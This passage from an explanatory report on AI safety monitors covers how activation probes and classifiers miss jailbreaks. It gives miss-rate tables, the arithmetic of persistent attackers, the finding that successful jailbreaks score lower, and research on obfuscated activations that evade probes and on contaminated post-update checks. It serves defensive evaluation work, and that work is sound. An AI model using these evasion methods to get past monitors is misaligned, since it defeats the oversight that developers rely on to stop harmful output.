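Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned in 2025 that probes might do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because a probe is built into the model that the attacker is already trying to manipulate. Their own test attacks were not aimed at their low-compute monitors. On those attacks, two-stage systems sometimes did slightly better than the compute-intensive classifier alone, because the first stage removed some of that classifier's false positives. The researchers cautioned that this advantage might disappear against attackers who found the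 first stage easier to fool.

Google's results show that the choice of attacks can greatly affect how well a probe does in testing. Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on ordinary short attacks, published jailbreaks and new red-team prompts written by Gemini. The table gives the share of attacks missed by each of six of the twelve probes.

| Probe | Ordinary short attacks | Published jailbreaks | Red-team prompts |
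|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling / rolling (selected) | 8.6% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Rolling / MultiMax | 8.1% | 3.6% | 23.0% |
| AlphaEvolve, final | 9.7% | 11.3% | 27.6% |
| Attention / attention | 10.0% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Linear, mean / mean | 13.7% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention / MultiMax | 8.4% | 0.8% | 3.9% |

The selected probe caught nearly all the published jailbreaks but missed more than 40% of the red-team prompts. Across all twelve probes, the rank correlation between miss rates on published jailbreaks and on red-team prompts was only 0.40. Miss rates on ordinary short attacks better predicted how the probes ranked on red-team prompts, with a correlation of 0.65, but the red-team miss rates were typically about three times as high as those on the short attacks. The probe in the last row is an exception because it flags so much, including 70% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

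Even 42.5% isn't an upper limit, because Gemini wrote each of these prompts in a single attempt. The test measures how well monitors handle a new style of attack more than how well they withstand an attacker who keeps trying to beat a particular monitor. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

### What happens when attackers try again

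A miss rate measured on a fixed collection is an average over attacks that someone else selected. An attacker needs only one success and can stop once it comes. If each attempt has an independent probability m of getting past the monitor, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ.

With a miss rate of 5% and 50 attempts, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. Cutting the miss rate to 1% lowers that chance only to 39%. To keep it below 5%, the monitor would have to miss no more than about 1 attack in 1,000. On these assumptions, a persistent attacker needs an average of 20 attempts to get past a monitor that detects 95% of attacks.

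Real attempts aren't independent, because someone who slightly rewords a failed request will usually fail again. Suppose there are ten styles of attack, and the monitor misses 1% of attempts in nine of them and 41% in the tenth. The average miss rate is still 5%. An attacker who picks one style at random and uses it for all 50 attempts has a 46% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who makes five attempts in each style has a 95% chance, slightly higher than if the attempts were independent. Correlation therefore helps the developer mainly against attackers who don't vary their approach.

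An attacker can also learn from the results. After finding the tenth style, they could keep using it and would face a miss rate of 41%. The developer's average was correct for the mix of attacks it tested, but attackers will not keep to that mix. The miss rate for each style is therefore more informative than the average, and the highest rate is the most relevant to a determined attacker. A style nobody has thought of yet could have an even higher rate.

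Companies can limit how many attempts an attacker gets. If the company closes an account after three flagged requests, an attacker facing a 5% miss rate has a 14% chance of success per account. They would need about 17 accounts to make 50 attempts, which takes time and money and gives the company more chances to notice a pattern. But this rule is only practical if false positives are rare for every kind of user. At the 26% rate that the 2025 classifiers had on difficult chemistry questions, a legitimate chemist would lose their account after about 12 such questions.

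Getting past the monitor may also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA's hardest questions using two attacks related to ones that had defeated the older design. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with the first attack and to 49% with the second; guessing would give 25%. An attacker who needs reliable instructions might gain little from the first attack. The second reduced accuracy considerably less, and the researchers expect attackers to find others that do less harm to the answers.

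Sharma and colleagues use a simple calculation to show why partial answers matter in a long project. They assume that a person has a 95% chance of completing each step after a fully detailed answer and a 50% chance after a partial one. They also assume that 60% of answers are detailed and the rest partial, based on their most successful red-teamer's results. The average chance of completing a step is then 77%, and the chance of completing ten steps is about 7%, compared with 60% using an unguarded model. They treat the steps as independent, but real people can notice mistakes and ask again, so the true difference is probably smaller. Still, the calculation shows that a developer estimating harm needs to know both how many answers were missed and how useful they were.

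### Successful attacks can have lower scores

Even when attackers don't try to evade the monitor, it can miss a larger share of the attacks that the model answers than of all attacks, because the answered attacks may be the ones it scores lowest. This happened in Mishra and colleagues' tests.

In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested for this with Active Attention Probing, which inserts a short learned sequence at a fixed place before the user's message and measures how much attention the model pays to that sequence. A classifier turns those measurements into a harmfulness score. The method differs from an activation probe, but both are trained to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones using the model's internal state.

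The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, each with and without added jailbreak text. The model answered 5% of the harmful requests without the jailbreak text and 27% with it. The added text also lowered the AUROC for separating harmful from harmless prompts from 0.936 to 0.803.

They then compared the 27 successful jailbreaks with the 73 failures. The AUROC was 0.220, so successful attacks usually scored lower than failed ones. The table shows how this affected a filter with its threshold set on harmless prompts.

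| Intended false-positive rate | All 100 attacks missed | Failed attacks missed | Successful attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 65% | 58% | 85% |
| 10% | 33% | 19% | 70% |

Lowering the threshold from the first row to the second would halve the overall miss rate, but the filter would still miss 19 of the 27 successful attacks. The filter does reduce harm, and at the stricter threshold it blocks about 2.6 times as many successful attacks as random blocking would with the same number of false positives. But the model alone would have stopped most of the attacks that the filter detects.

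Four other internal measures, including the model's own tendency to refuse, showed the same effect, with AUROCs between 0.145 and 0.248 for the same comparison. On 350 jailbreak prompts from another dataset, the main method's AUROC was 0.359. The effect was weaker on Mistral, which already answered 68% of the plain harmful requests. There the AUROC for the model's own score was 0.470, close to chance, as we might expect if the model's refusals filter out few of the attacks.

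These estimates are imprecise because there were only 27 successes. The 95% confidence interval for the AUROC of 0.220 runs from 0.109 to 0.343. The labels for which replies were harmful came from language models. Under a second model's labels, only 14 of the 27 were successes, although the AUROC was the same.

A developer can partly correct for the problem by training a classifier to predict which attacks will succeed. When Luo and colleagues did this with the same internal measurements, the AUROC was 0.930 on new requests and 0.875 on an unfamiliar kind of jailbreak, but only 0.725 on the other dataset, so this classifier also depends on the attacks a developer has collected. A simpler precaution is to report the miss rate separately for attacks that the model answers. The miss rate on Google's red-team prompts already roughly measures this, because the researchers checked that the replies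 were harmful. That may be one reason the probes missed so many of those prompts.

### Attackers who target the monitor

Attackers who know about a monitor can also try to defeat it directly. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) first tested probes on ordinary jailbreaks. At a 1% false-positive rate, logistic regression and small neural-network probes detected more than 90% of attacks for the median type of jailbreak. They then found that attackers can make activations look benign while still getting harmful output, although this made the model less accurate on a difficult programming task. The high detection rates on ordinary jailbreaks therefore gave no warning that the probes could be evaded this way.

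Attackers can also target the tests a developer runs after updating a model. Shire and Kim found that a hostile update can evade checks that use no labels, and that if the reference data is contaminated, a monitor with a newly set threshold can miss nearly all harmful prompts.

*Activation Monitoring* (2024) found that probes were more robust to attack than text classifiers at every level of access the attackers had. This is consistent with the results of Bailey and colleagues, because a probe can be harder to defeat than a text classifier and still be defeated. The comparison matters more than those results to a developer choosing between the two, but it doesn't give the miss rate to expect against a new attacker.

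*Activation Monitoring* also found that the errors of probes and text classifiers were uncorrelated. Similarly, on Cunningham, Wei and colleagues' red-team exchanges, the probe's scores agreed less closely with an external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. If two monitors each missed 10% of attacks independently, only 1% would get past both. In Anthropic's system, however, this benefit is limited to the attacks that the probe escalates.
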